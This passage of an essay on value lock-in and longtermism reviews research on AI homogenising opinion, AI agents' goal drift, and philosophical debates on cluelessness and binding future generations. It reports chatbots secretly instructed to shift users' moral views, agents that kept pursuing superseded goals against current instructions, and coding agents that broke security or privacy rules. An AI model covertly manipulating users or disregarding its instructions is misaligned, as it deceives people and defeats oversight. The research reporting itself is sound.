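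The theorem doesn't give the size of the group's error. If 100 users and the AI trust each other completely, the group's answer stays close to the average of the first measurements, which is typically off by only about a tenth of one person's usual error. The result is more worrying if the early users share a prejudice, because the loop would preserve it and later evidence couldn't correct it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people usually trust each individual less in a large group, and that fact-checking, or anything a model learns without relying on people, would counteract the loop.

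They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the 100 then revised their opinions. The four topics came from a debating forum on Reddit. One was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring when she was ill. Opinions on this began in two camps and averaged near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were close to 0.9. On every topic, the group ended up near one extreme.

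This differs somewhat from the formal model's prediction, since a group that started with an average of 0.5 should have stayed near 0.5 if the loop only recycled its early opinions. The language model's own biases may have moved the average. The simulation included no humans, and the agents received no new evidence. Including people might change the result. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

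*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar loop using just three quantities: human cognition, data quality and model capability. As people in the simulation relied more on AI, the system moved to a stable state with little diversity. This shows what could happen under the chosen equations, but it doesn't measure what is happening to real people.

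### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their data. They used about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, which the researchers arranged in a tree, with general subjects near the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

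To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. If the tree has T concepts and the branch has B, their measure is

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

Diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of a thousand.

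The researchers first tested whether diversity fell over the year. On the main measure, it fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, since newer versions had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. At the last switch, though, four of the six measures showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards.

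A drop in overall diversity could just mean that different people had started using the website. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that the kinds of conversation people had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot changed about three times as much across the whole population as they did for individual users, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. They also found that a larger edition of WildChat contained unusually many expert users and automated requests, which makes that dataset a poor guide to how most people use chatbots.

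Qiu and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by following the same people, the most active 1 per cent of users, over time. They controlled for language, date and several other factors. All six measures fell after version updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). One of the two significant measures tracks how evenly a user's conversations are spread across topics. On that measure, each update had a small effect, lowering diversity by about a seventh of a standard deviation of the unexplained variation.

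Even a clear drop at each update wouldn't show that the loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the date of its training data, and people may ask it different things because it is better at some tasks. The study also measures what people bring up rather than what they believe. Someone who asks only about abortion for a month has narrowed their topics but may have become less sure of their opinion. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happen.

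### How long a chatbot's influence lasts

The loop works only if chatbots change people's views for long enough to affect what they write later. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for a stricter one if the rating was below 5.

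When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people are asked again, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The comparison cases alone couldn't rule it out, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose movements could cancel out.

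Other effects have faded sooner. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that defied people's expectations about political partisans reduced polarisation, but the effect didn't last. Frequent use might have a more durable effect than one conversation, but neither experiment tested that.

### Whether AI agents keep their goals

Someone who wanted to lock in values might rely on AI to enforce them, which would require the AI to keep its own goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents do this by putting them in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, they received news reports and emails that favoured the opposite goal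 but contained no order to adopt it.

To score drift, the researchers measured how far the pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal.

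In a harder test, an agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted from that goal in what it bought, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits.

The agents seem to have drifted mainly because they copied their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the record of earlier trading with one repeated word, the agents drifted much less, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the amount of random text. The researchers regard this as only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

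Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with firmly worded instructions and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and could read the record of the older model's drift, it often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Models recovered better in a second simulation, in which they had to put insured patients first in an emergency room despite pressure to treat the sickest first.

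This matters for the proposal, described earlier, to keep an institution's AI loyal by resetting it to a stored original. A fresh copy could pick up its predecessor's drift by reading the predecessor's files, and copies checking one another might all pick it up from the same files.

Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions after 15 quarters. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This counts as drift because the models disobeyed their current instructions, but it could equally be described as a goal that lasted too long.

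Agents can also depart from their instructions because of values they acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule to follow, and put comments in the code arguing against the rule. When told to favour speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth step, but it showed no similar drift when told to favour security over speed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in a less cautious direction, away from a rule that protected users' privacy.

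An agent with unstable instructions may still have fairly stable trained values. Later training can change those values, and *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that how well they survive depends on what that training covers.

### From short experiments to long-run persistence

If Qiu and colleagues are right, AI could make human opinion more uniform and harder to correct. The goal-drift experiments, however, suggest that some AI systems would not reliably preserve anybody's values. Both could be true, because a chatbot can repeat what most people already think without having a stable goal. Goal drift therefore makes it harder to lock in values deliberately, but not to lock them in by accident.

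Neither result shows a long-lasting effect. The WildChat data show conversations becoming less varied over one year, which is very different from a belief lasting for millions of years. The weaknesses of particular agents may be even more temporary, since most of the newer models did not drift in the basic test that had made earlier ones drift.

Success in these tests is just as hard to extrapolate. Even if an agent had a 1.2 per cent chance of drifting in each run, it would complete 240 runs without drifting about one time in twenty. If an institution gave such an agent one similar job a day, the first failure would come after about 83 days on average. For a 37 per cent chance of a million years without failure, the risk per job would have to be about one in 365 million. Researchers would need about a billion runs without drift to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low. Checks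 by other copies of the agent might let an institution survive some failures.

A more relevant test would measure whether an agent's goal becomes less likely to change over time, as it would have to for the goal to last forever. Researchers could run agents through thousands of steps and several replacements, and compare how fast their goals drift early and late in the run. They could also give many copies of an agent the same misleading evidence and count how often they make the same mistake.

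*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse a model's preference and how much the model's other abilities suffer as a result. It predicts that, if lock-in is developing, both will increase as models become more capable. It also predicts that new models will inherit settled traits from old ones. The paper reports no results for either prediction.

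Qiu and colleagues suggest studying human opinion through randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot tells some users. To learn about lock-in, researchers would have to follow people's beliefs for years, then remove the influence or offer good evidence against the beliefs it encouraged, and see whether the variety of opinion returned. They should also start similar groups with different opinions, to test whether the outcome depended on those starting opinions.

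The experiment would also need a comparison group that AI had hardly influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether any human behaviour is still free of AI's influence. If none is, researchers could compare people with more and less exposure to AI, but they might miss any change that had already reached everyone.

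## Whether anyone can tell which lasting change is better

Someone who knew which laws and values would last for a billion years would still need to know which of them to support. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we have no justified view on which of two actions has the better long-run consequences. Schwitzgebel's negligibility argument assumed that we could guess which actions help, but he also argues that we can't. If he is right about the far future, it hardly matters whether lock-in is possible, because nobody would know what to lock in or prevent from being locked in.

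### A peaceful exit and a useful war

Schwitzgebel tells two stories in which an apparent disaster turns out well. The first starts from the lack of any sign of civilisations elsewhere in the universe, which may be because technological species soon destroy themselves. Suppose humans will almost certainly do so within 10,000 years, and will ruin the planet for many other animals in the process. If people instead stopped having children now and died out peacefully, dolphins and other creatures capable of pleasure might thrive for a very long time.

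He attaches some deliberately rough figures. The Earth is worth X a year with humans and other thriving species, X/100 with the other species alone, and X/200 after a human catastrophe. Over a billion years, the totals are

humans stay, then destroy themselves: 10^4 × X + 10^9 × X/200 ≈ 5 million X

humans leave now: 10^9 × X/100 = 10 million X.

Leaving comes out twice as good, even though the figures credit humans with 99 per cent of the planet's value.

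The result is fragile, because the two options would be equal if humanity had about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving the whole billion years. Schwitzgebel expects this reply and answers that a better species might evolve if humans were gone, perhaps descendants of dolphins or bonobos who cared more about play, art and love than about technology and conquest. Without powerful weapons, they might also be more likely to survive. If their lives were as good as ours, humanity's chance of surviving would have to exceed theirs by about half a percentage point for the two options to be equal, and nobody can estimate either chance that precisely.

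In the second story, the world has a nuclear war now. There is a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. If it doesn't, the survivors are so shaken that they take more care for the next 10,000 years, and the risk of extinction falls from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent a century. The chances of surviving those 10,000 years are

without the war: 0.98^100 ≈ 13.3 per cent

with the war: 0.95 × 0.981^100 ≈ 14.0 per cent.

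It would also be best not to delay, because weapons may be more powerful in a hundred years, and the chance of surviving such a war might then be only 75 per cent.

Schwitzgebel tells his two stories to make us suspend judgement, not to recommend extinction or war. He borrows the method from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who set arguments of equal weight against each other. He thinks it is easy to invent a story that connects a present action to the distant future and put numbers on it, and that we probably choose between such stories by what appeals to us. He thinks the story in which research on existential risk leads to permanently good values is no more plausible than his own two.

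He also claims more than that the odds are close. If we were 50.1 per cent confident that preventing a war was better in the long run, the enormous stakes would still give us a strong reason to prevent it. So he suggests treating a long-run benefit of any given size as exactly as likely as a harm of that size, or else accepting that expected-value reasoning fails here.

### Whether the stories are equally plausible

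The story about the war depends on people remembering its lesson. On Schwitzgebel's figures, their extra caution has to last about 5,000 years, roughly as long as people have had writing, to make up for the initial 5 per cent risk. In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, Chappell called an earlier version of the story far-fetched. People weren't investing seriously in preventing the next pandemic even after two years of Covid, so he doubted that a rebuilt civilisation would learn much from a tragedy in its distant past. He also thought the war might permanently prevent an advanced civilisation from returning.

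In the comments, Schwitzgebel answered that permanent damage seemed unlikely, and that people who knew their history could well become more cautious. The two then argued about whether anything reliably improves humanity's course. Chappell's examples included liberal institutions, economic growth, basic research and moral progress. Schwitzgebel replied that growth and knowledge also make it easier for people to destroy themselves, which is plausibly why the twenty-first century is more dangerous than the seventeenth.

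Chappell accepted that some technologies bring new dangers. But he held that greater abilities are good by default, and that anyone who thinks otherwise about a particular case has to give a special reason. Treating every imaginable bad result as equally likely would be like refusing to save a drowning child in case the child grew up to be another Hitler.

He seems right that an imaginable bad outcome isn't enough to balance a likely good one. But his default is less secure for economic growth than for avoiding nuclear war, because growth regularly produces dangerous technology. Schwitzgebel also allows that cluelessness depends on the actions available. He accepts that someone able to obliterate the Earth would have a good chance of making the billion-year future much worse.

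### Infinitely many consequences

Schwitzgebel also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on how plausible any such story is. He thinks current physics suggests that the universe will last for ever. Raising a hand disturbs some particles, which disturb others, without end. Over infinite time, chance fluctuations produce new galaxies, where the disturbances eventually give a diplomat cancer and help an astronomer win a prize. Almost every action would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

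Suppose someone can either give a million dollars to a good charity, with a near-term benefit of m, or use it to burn down a neighbour's house, with a near-term benefit of n (presumably negative). The totals are

charity: m + ∞ − ∞

arson: n + ∞ − ∞.

Neither sum has a value, so the sums can't show that either action is better. Doubting the physics doesn't solve the problem, because a person who is 99.9 per cent sure that the universe isn't like this still gets an expected value of 0.999 × m + 0.001 × (∞ − ∞) for the charity, which is also undefined.

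This is a problem for anyone who adds up all the consequences of an action without giving less weight to later ones. It affects someone who buys bednets to save children this year just as much as someone who hopes to influence the year one billion, so it gives no special reason to prefer near-term causes. Either of them could ignore everything after the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. Schwitzgebel replies that if ignorance justifies a cutoff at that point, it could justify an earlier one. That is fair, but an earlier cutoff would need its own evidence that we are ignorant of what happens after it.

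Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest a more principled repair, which compares the prospects of two actions location by location, so that equal prospects cancel out. Schwitzgebel doubts that this fully works, because the expected value at some locations may be infinite or undefined.

### Greaves and MacAskill on kinds of cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill call the shopper's situation simple cluelessness. They think it is harmless because the unpredictable effects cancel out. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, saving children's lives may change the size of a country's population, which could later affect its wealth, its politics and the climate.

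In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich describes Greaves's proposal to respond to complex cluelessness by focusing on projects that aim at the long term from the start. A funder of AI safety research, for example, can at least point to an intended long-run effect.

Greaves and MacAskill also discuss whether to use a single probability for something so uncertain. Perhaps a reasonable person should have a range of probabilities, and prefer one option only if it does better across the whole range. If bednets did better on some probabilities in the range and AI safety on others, neither would be clearly better. They don't think a reasonable range includes probabilities so pessimistic that bednets win. But they are less sure of this than they are that such probabilities would be unreasonable as a single best estimate.

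Other people simply dislike unknown odds. Greaves and MacAskill think this aversion is irrational and wouldn't clearly favour near-term causes anyway. Suppose you will win $100 if somebody draws a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. If you add a second bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black, you are certain to get $100, even though the second bet's odds are also unknown. Likewise, an altruist who wants less uncertainty about how the world turns out may have reason to fund work whose effect is uncertain.

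Their remaining case is conscious unawareness, which means knowing that you have failed to think of something important. Their example is a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future, but who probably wouldn't have considered the benefits of science and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can add a catch-all to the calculation for possibilities we haven't thought of. Discovering one of them might change the answer, but so might any new information, and it is still rational to act on what we now believe.

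### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The catch-all has to have a value, and it is hard to see where that value would come from. This is the starting point of a recent challenge. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that unawareness makes the expected values of different strategies impossible to compare. (The post is the third in a series.)

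Suppose the known effects of a treaty are worth +10, while its unknown effects could on average be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000. The total is then between −990 and +1,010. Discovering another benefit worth 5 changes the range to between −985 and +1,015, but it is still just as unclear whether the treaty does more good than harm. We also can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out. New technologies have often caused harm that nobody foresaw, which is a reason to expect the unknown effects to be bad. But people may notice the drawbacks of acting more readily than the drawbacks of doing nothing, which is a reason to be more optimistic. There is no obvious way to weigh these reasons against each other.

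DiGiovanni summarises his argument in *Cluelessness* (2026). It has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised agent, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, the expected values cannot be compared.
3. For any pair of actions, our understanding is that coarse.

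He concludes that, as impartial altruists, we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other.

Some critics have attacked the third premise with hypothetical cases. According to *The Train to Arbitraryland*, such cases make the most radical readings of the conclusion implausible. An easy case would be a choice between two futures that are identical except that one contains an extra million years of torture. If we can judge that case, some level of understanding must be good enough, and it is unclear why we should fall short of it in every real choice.

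Another reply, made in *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, is that the premise is about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, which we might be able to work out indirectly. A patient who doesn't understand the physiology can still have good reason to think a specialist would recommend an operation. For the far future, Tomasik has suggested looking at what worked before. An altruist in 1800 couldn't have foreseen AI, but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions were worth promoting. This is some evidence in favour of those things, though we can infer little about the next billion years from two centuries of good results.

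DiGiovanni's argument exposes a gap in Greaves and MacAskill's reply. They say it is rational to act on our present estimates, but the dispute is about whether we have any estimate of the catch-all. Saving money or doing research for later generations doesn't avoid the problem either, because we would need some reason to think they will do more good than harm with what we give them.

But the conclusion applies to much more than work for the far future. Saving a drowning child also has unknown long-run effects, so an impartial altruist would have no justified preference for doing that either. Some philosophers respond by "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences they have no idea about and comparing actions by the rest. It isn't obvious how to divide the consequences, and many people would set aside everything after the next century or so. Whether a permanent dictatorship should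 be counted depends on how much we can say about it now.

### Judging a dictatorship that might become permanent

Suppose a ruler who tortures his opponents will soon be able to stay in power forever. A citizen who tries to stop him is choosing which persistent state to aim for. She therefore mainly needs to judge which state is better, and she can already describe one of them.

But she can only describe the regime as it is at the start. It could last for a billion years and give up torture after fifty. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values, but he still expects the lasting effects to be particularly bad. People who seek that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to justify himself to anyone who disagrees. And when the world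 is run on one person's values, people with different moral views can no longer strike bargains that give each of them much of what they want.

These are good reasons to fear the first decades of a dictatorship, but they would apply a million years later only if something had preserved the ruler or the traits that made him dangerous. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the dictatorship is worse than the alternative by 10 units a year, but that after 10,000 years its early cruelty no longer indicates which would be better. The expected loss is then 100,000 units. A 1 per cent chance that the cruelty is locked in for a billion years would add another 100 million units. So almost all of the citizen's far-future reason to resist comes from this 1 per cent chance.

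Knowing that a state is bad now doesn't tell us that it will stay bad, even if it is certain to last. We need to know which of its features will last, and whether they are bad whatever else changes. Torture is a strong candidate for such a feature, because it is hard to imagine a change in technology or taste that would make it good for the victims. Censorship is a weaker candidate. If a ruler has designed his subjects to approve of him, their lives might even rank highly under a moral theory based on satisfying preferences.

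Schwitzgebel could also tell a story in which the dictatorship is the lesser evil because its surveillance prevents a war that would have killed everyone. That story isn't absurd, so the citizen can't treat tyranny as the only danger. But she can compare two specific dangers, which she can't do when deciding whether to go shopping.

Stopping the dictator might also raise or lower the risk of human extinction. If the person trying to stop the dictator had no idea whether extinction would be good or bad in the long run, she could also become unsure whether anything else she did was good or bad in the long run.

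### Who might take our place

It is easier to establish that extinction is permanent than to establish how bad it would be in the long run, which depends on the future that humanity would otherwise have had and on whether anything replaces us.

As described earlier, MacAskill estimates at least even odds that another species would replace us if we went extinct, and roughly even odds that aliens would if no such species did. That leaves at most about a 25 per cent chance that our part of the universe would stay empty, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. If the replacements were as good as we are on average, preventing extinction would be worth roughly 75 per cent less than it first appears.

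The calculation is simple. Let V be the expected value of human-originating civilisation and W the expected value of a replacement, if there is one. Preventing extinction is worth

V − 0.75 × W.

| How good a replacement would be | Value of preventing extinction, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 100 per cent |
| Half as good as us | 62.5 per cent |
| Equally good | 25 per cent |
| A third better | zero |
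| Half as good again | −12.5 per cent |

This gives Schwitzgebel's dolphins a more exact role. Complete indifference between humans and their replacements still favours preventing extinction, because a replacement might never come. To reverse the verdict, the replacements would have to be more than a third better on average. (Extinction would also kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to prevent it on almost any moral view.)

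The 75 per cent is a rough figure. If no intelligent species evolved on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years available, that would be some evidence that intelligence is rare, which would make aliens less likely too. A catastrophe that wiped out all life on Earth would leave only the aliens, so the reduction would be about 50 per cent.

V might not be positive. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the view that goodness has an upper limit, which a happy society in one solar system would nearly reach, while badness has no limit. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so on this view human survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of all of them being used to produce suffering were more than about one in 10^22. The paper reasonably treats this as an objection to the view, but the result also shows how much the case for survival depends on a theory of value.

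The need to compare civilisations is even clearer for AI takeover than for extinction, because the machines would probably replace us straight away. Someone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that the machines' civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most people believe this. He sees no strong reason why they should be entitled to that view but not to a view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

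He is right that nobody who accepts the first comparison can reject all others on principle. But the evidence may be better for some comparisons than for others. For example, if the machines had no conscious experiences, many people would think their civilisation worth almost nothing, and no two human governments differ that starkly.

### Trading extinction risk against a worse world

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, tells anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the persistence scepticism described earlier supports a narrower rule rather than Maxipok itself, which is to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. The paper rejects that scepticism on the grounds that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement about AI and the settlement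 of space rather than a calculation.

If other changes can last, we have to weigh them against survival. The paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, and let P′ and K′ be the same quantities after the action. Measured from zero value in a catastrophe, the benefit is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

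The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving world better or worse.

In the paper's example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The first part is +0.01 × K and the second is −0.05 × K, for a net loss of 4 per cent of K. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government.

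The example assumes the 5 per cent figure, but real governments would have to estimate it, with all the difficulties of judging a dictatorship a million years ahead. On the paper's figures, the world government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of extinction above 5 per cent. That threshold is higher if another civilisation might replace us. If an equally good one probably would, so that only a quarter of the future's value would be lost through extinction, the threshold would be 20 per cent. If the chance of replacement were half what MacAskill's figures suggest, it would be 8 per cent.

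## Whether later generations may be bound

Suppose someone knows which constitution would be best for the next million years and can make it permanent. The people living under it in the year 500,000 will have had no say in it. If they could easily repeal it, it probably wouldn't have lasted that long, and if they couldn't, its founders would have imposed it on them. The permanence that makes effort for the far future worthwhile therefore also makes that effort hard to justify to the people it affects.

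*A dilemma on longtermist planning*, written by a longtermist, approaches this worry through its claim about control over the future. It contrasts most people, who try to influence events within their own or their children's lifetimes, with longtermists, who give up some of that influence to have more over the distant future. Most people alive then will probably also care mainly about their own lifetimes. They may dislike what earlier longtermists settled for them, and they will have had no say in the exchange.

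The author compares this to the European colonisation of North America. Fair warning wouldn't have excused the colonists, even if Columbus had told the native leaders what was coming, given them a few rifles to copy and waited 200 years.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on similar grounds. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he accuses MacAskill and his movement of presuming to legislate for humanity without authority from the living or the unborn. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he pointed out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came about through conquest. He thinks this should put people off joining "team lock-in".

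### How far the comparison with colonisation holds

Whatever we do, including nothing, will affect the climate, languages and laws of people living in the year 3000. Europeans, by contrast, could have left alone the Native Americans, who already lived in America and had their own governments and plans. Our choices will also affect who is born, so a person who objects to a permanent constitution might never have existed without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It makes it harder to say that the constitution harmed that person, but it can't make every constitution acceptable. For example, a regime that bred people to be slaves couldn't justify doing so by pointing out that they wouldn't otherwise have been born.

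Doing nothing also leaves the decision to others. The post's author accepts this, and expects dreadful results if everyone with scruples about colonising the future stopped planning for it. In *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?*, Krznaric (2020) thinks people already colonise the future by neglecting it, because they leave nuclear waste and ecological damage there as if the future belonged to nobody, much as the British treated Australia as nobody's land.

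Everyone constantly affects later people without their consent, so doing so can't be wrong in itself. A narrower objection remains, to taking away decisions that people could have made for themselves. Parents choose a child's first language without asking, and hardly anyone objects. If they could fix her religion and career so that she could never change her mind, that would be much worse, even if they chose well.

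This complaint doesn't apply to everything that lasts. In the earlier example of the library, each generation was free to close it and chose not to, so the founders overruled nobody. If the founders had instead designed their descendants to love libraries, the descendants' approval would count for little.

The complaint is strongest on behalf of people who are alive now. The post's author thinks human choices may matter much less once AI is powerful enough to transform the world, so people may have only years or a few decades left in which they can lock in changes as easily as they can now. In that case, many of the people affected already exist and can be asked for their consent. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* advises people who must act at such a time not to lock in today's moral opinions or let a small group decide how the future goes.

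### The long reflection and the lock-in paradox

The main answer to the dilemma is to keep options open. The post's author tentatively concludes that this should take priority over making any particular improvement.

MacAskill and Ord have proposed an ambitious version called the long reflection. MacAskill, as quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what a good life is before taking any irreversible step, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars. *Long reflection*, an EA Forum glossary entry, gives Ord's suggested length as centuries or more. Greaves and her colleagues have suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million. A million-year reflection would itself nearly meet the definition of lock-in.

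MacAskill wants free speech and political experiments during this period, and perhaps international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. But these arrangements won't survive if the first sufficiently powerful group can abolish them. People therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Forethought's report on AGI and lock-in similarly argues that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

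A ban on ruling for life closes one option and protects many others, so there is no contradiction here. But such bans aren't neutral. Schliesser points out that promoting open-minded and exploratory values is different from accepting that many people are close-minded and intend to stay that way. A community that believes God has already revealed how to live may see centuries of moral debate as somebody else's idea of a good society.

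The more recent and more general idea in MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) may suit such a community slightly better. A viatopia is a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is only one form it might take. MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of goods that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. Since nobody can ask later generations for their consent, giving them things they would almost certainly accept may be the best substitute. However, his provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn it, so the paradox still applies.

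### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, worries that a power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition could itself cause lock-in. Many small choices, made by many people in similar ways, often add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

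Hanson also doubts that deliberation has changed values much. If he is right, the reflection could create this danger and produce little moral progress.

A defender might propose a weaker version that allows ordinary social change and forbids only a few drastic steps, such as settling other star systems. That would need a much less intrusive government. But for as long as the reflection lasted, that government would still have to stop every group that wanted to leave, and society might meanwhile lose interest in reflecting.

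MacAskill's later proposals partly meet the objection, though he doesn't present them as a reply to Hanson. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he recommends that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years. The period could also be measured in computation, which would make sense if AI compressed centuries of political change into a few years. Thomas Jefferson held that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Starting with interim agreements helped to persuade countries other than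 the United States to join.

An expiry date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. A government with a loyal robot army could stay on after its mandate ran out, so other groups would need enough power to make it leave. MacAskill recognises that developing AGI in a single project could create an extremely powerful entity, and he prefers plans that divide power among several companies or countries. This is a sensible response to Hanson, but dividing power also makes it harder to enforce a pause on everyone.

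Schliesser also wants institutions that prevent empires and protect a variety of values. He notes that the period of Chinese philosophy MacAskill admires for its openness, the Hundred Schools of Thought, is also known as the Warring States period. He thinks a society can have such variety without constant war, but the example shows that divided power can be dangerous too.

### A law that needs a large majority to repeal

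Suppose legislators vote every 25 years on whether to repeal a law protecting freedom of worship. On average 40 per cent of them want repeal, but the share varies independently from vote to vote, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Repeal would succeed in about 16 per cent of votes if it needed a simple majority, but in only about 0.4 per cent if it needed two-thirds.

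The last column of the table shows what happens if opinion then shifts for good, so that on average 60 per cent want repeal.

| Majority needed for repeal | Average life of the law if 40 per cent want repeal | Average wait for repeal once 60 per cent want it |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 160 years | 30 years |
| Two-thirds | 6,500 years | 100 years |
| Three-quarters | 107,000 years | 370 years |
| Nine-tenths | 87 million years | 18,500 years |

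The two-thirds rule does well on both measures. It protects the law from temporary majorities for thousands of years, but allows the law to be changed about a century after public opinion has settled against it. Under the nine-tenths rule, a law that most people usually opposed would stay in force for longer than farming has existed.

The longest figures aren't realistic, because they assume that only a vote can end the law. If revolution or conquest had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it each year, the law would last at most 1,000 years on average under any voting rule, and about 870 under the two-thirds rule. A demanding voting rule isn't enough for lock-in today, but it could be if AI enforced the constitution reliably. In a small-scale version of the lock-in paradox, the two-thirds requirement would also have to apply to its own repeal, because otherwise a simple majority could abolish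 it and then repeal the law.

How far a law binds later people depends on its content as well as on the vote needed to change it. A law making everyone attend one church could last just as long as a law protecting freedom of worship, but it would leave them much less choice. Under freedom of worship, they can keep, change or abandon their religion, and lose only the power to decide for others.

Under Jefferson's rule, a majority would have to renew the law every 19 years, and on the original figures it would last only about 120 years. Expiry dates therefore seem best for questions people don't yet understand, such as how to share out resources in space. They only weakly protect the freedoms later generations would need to make their own choices.

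### When to stop keeping options open

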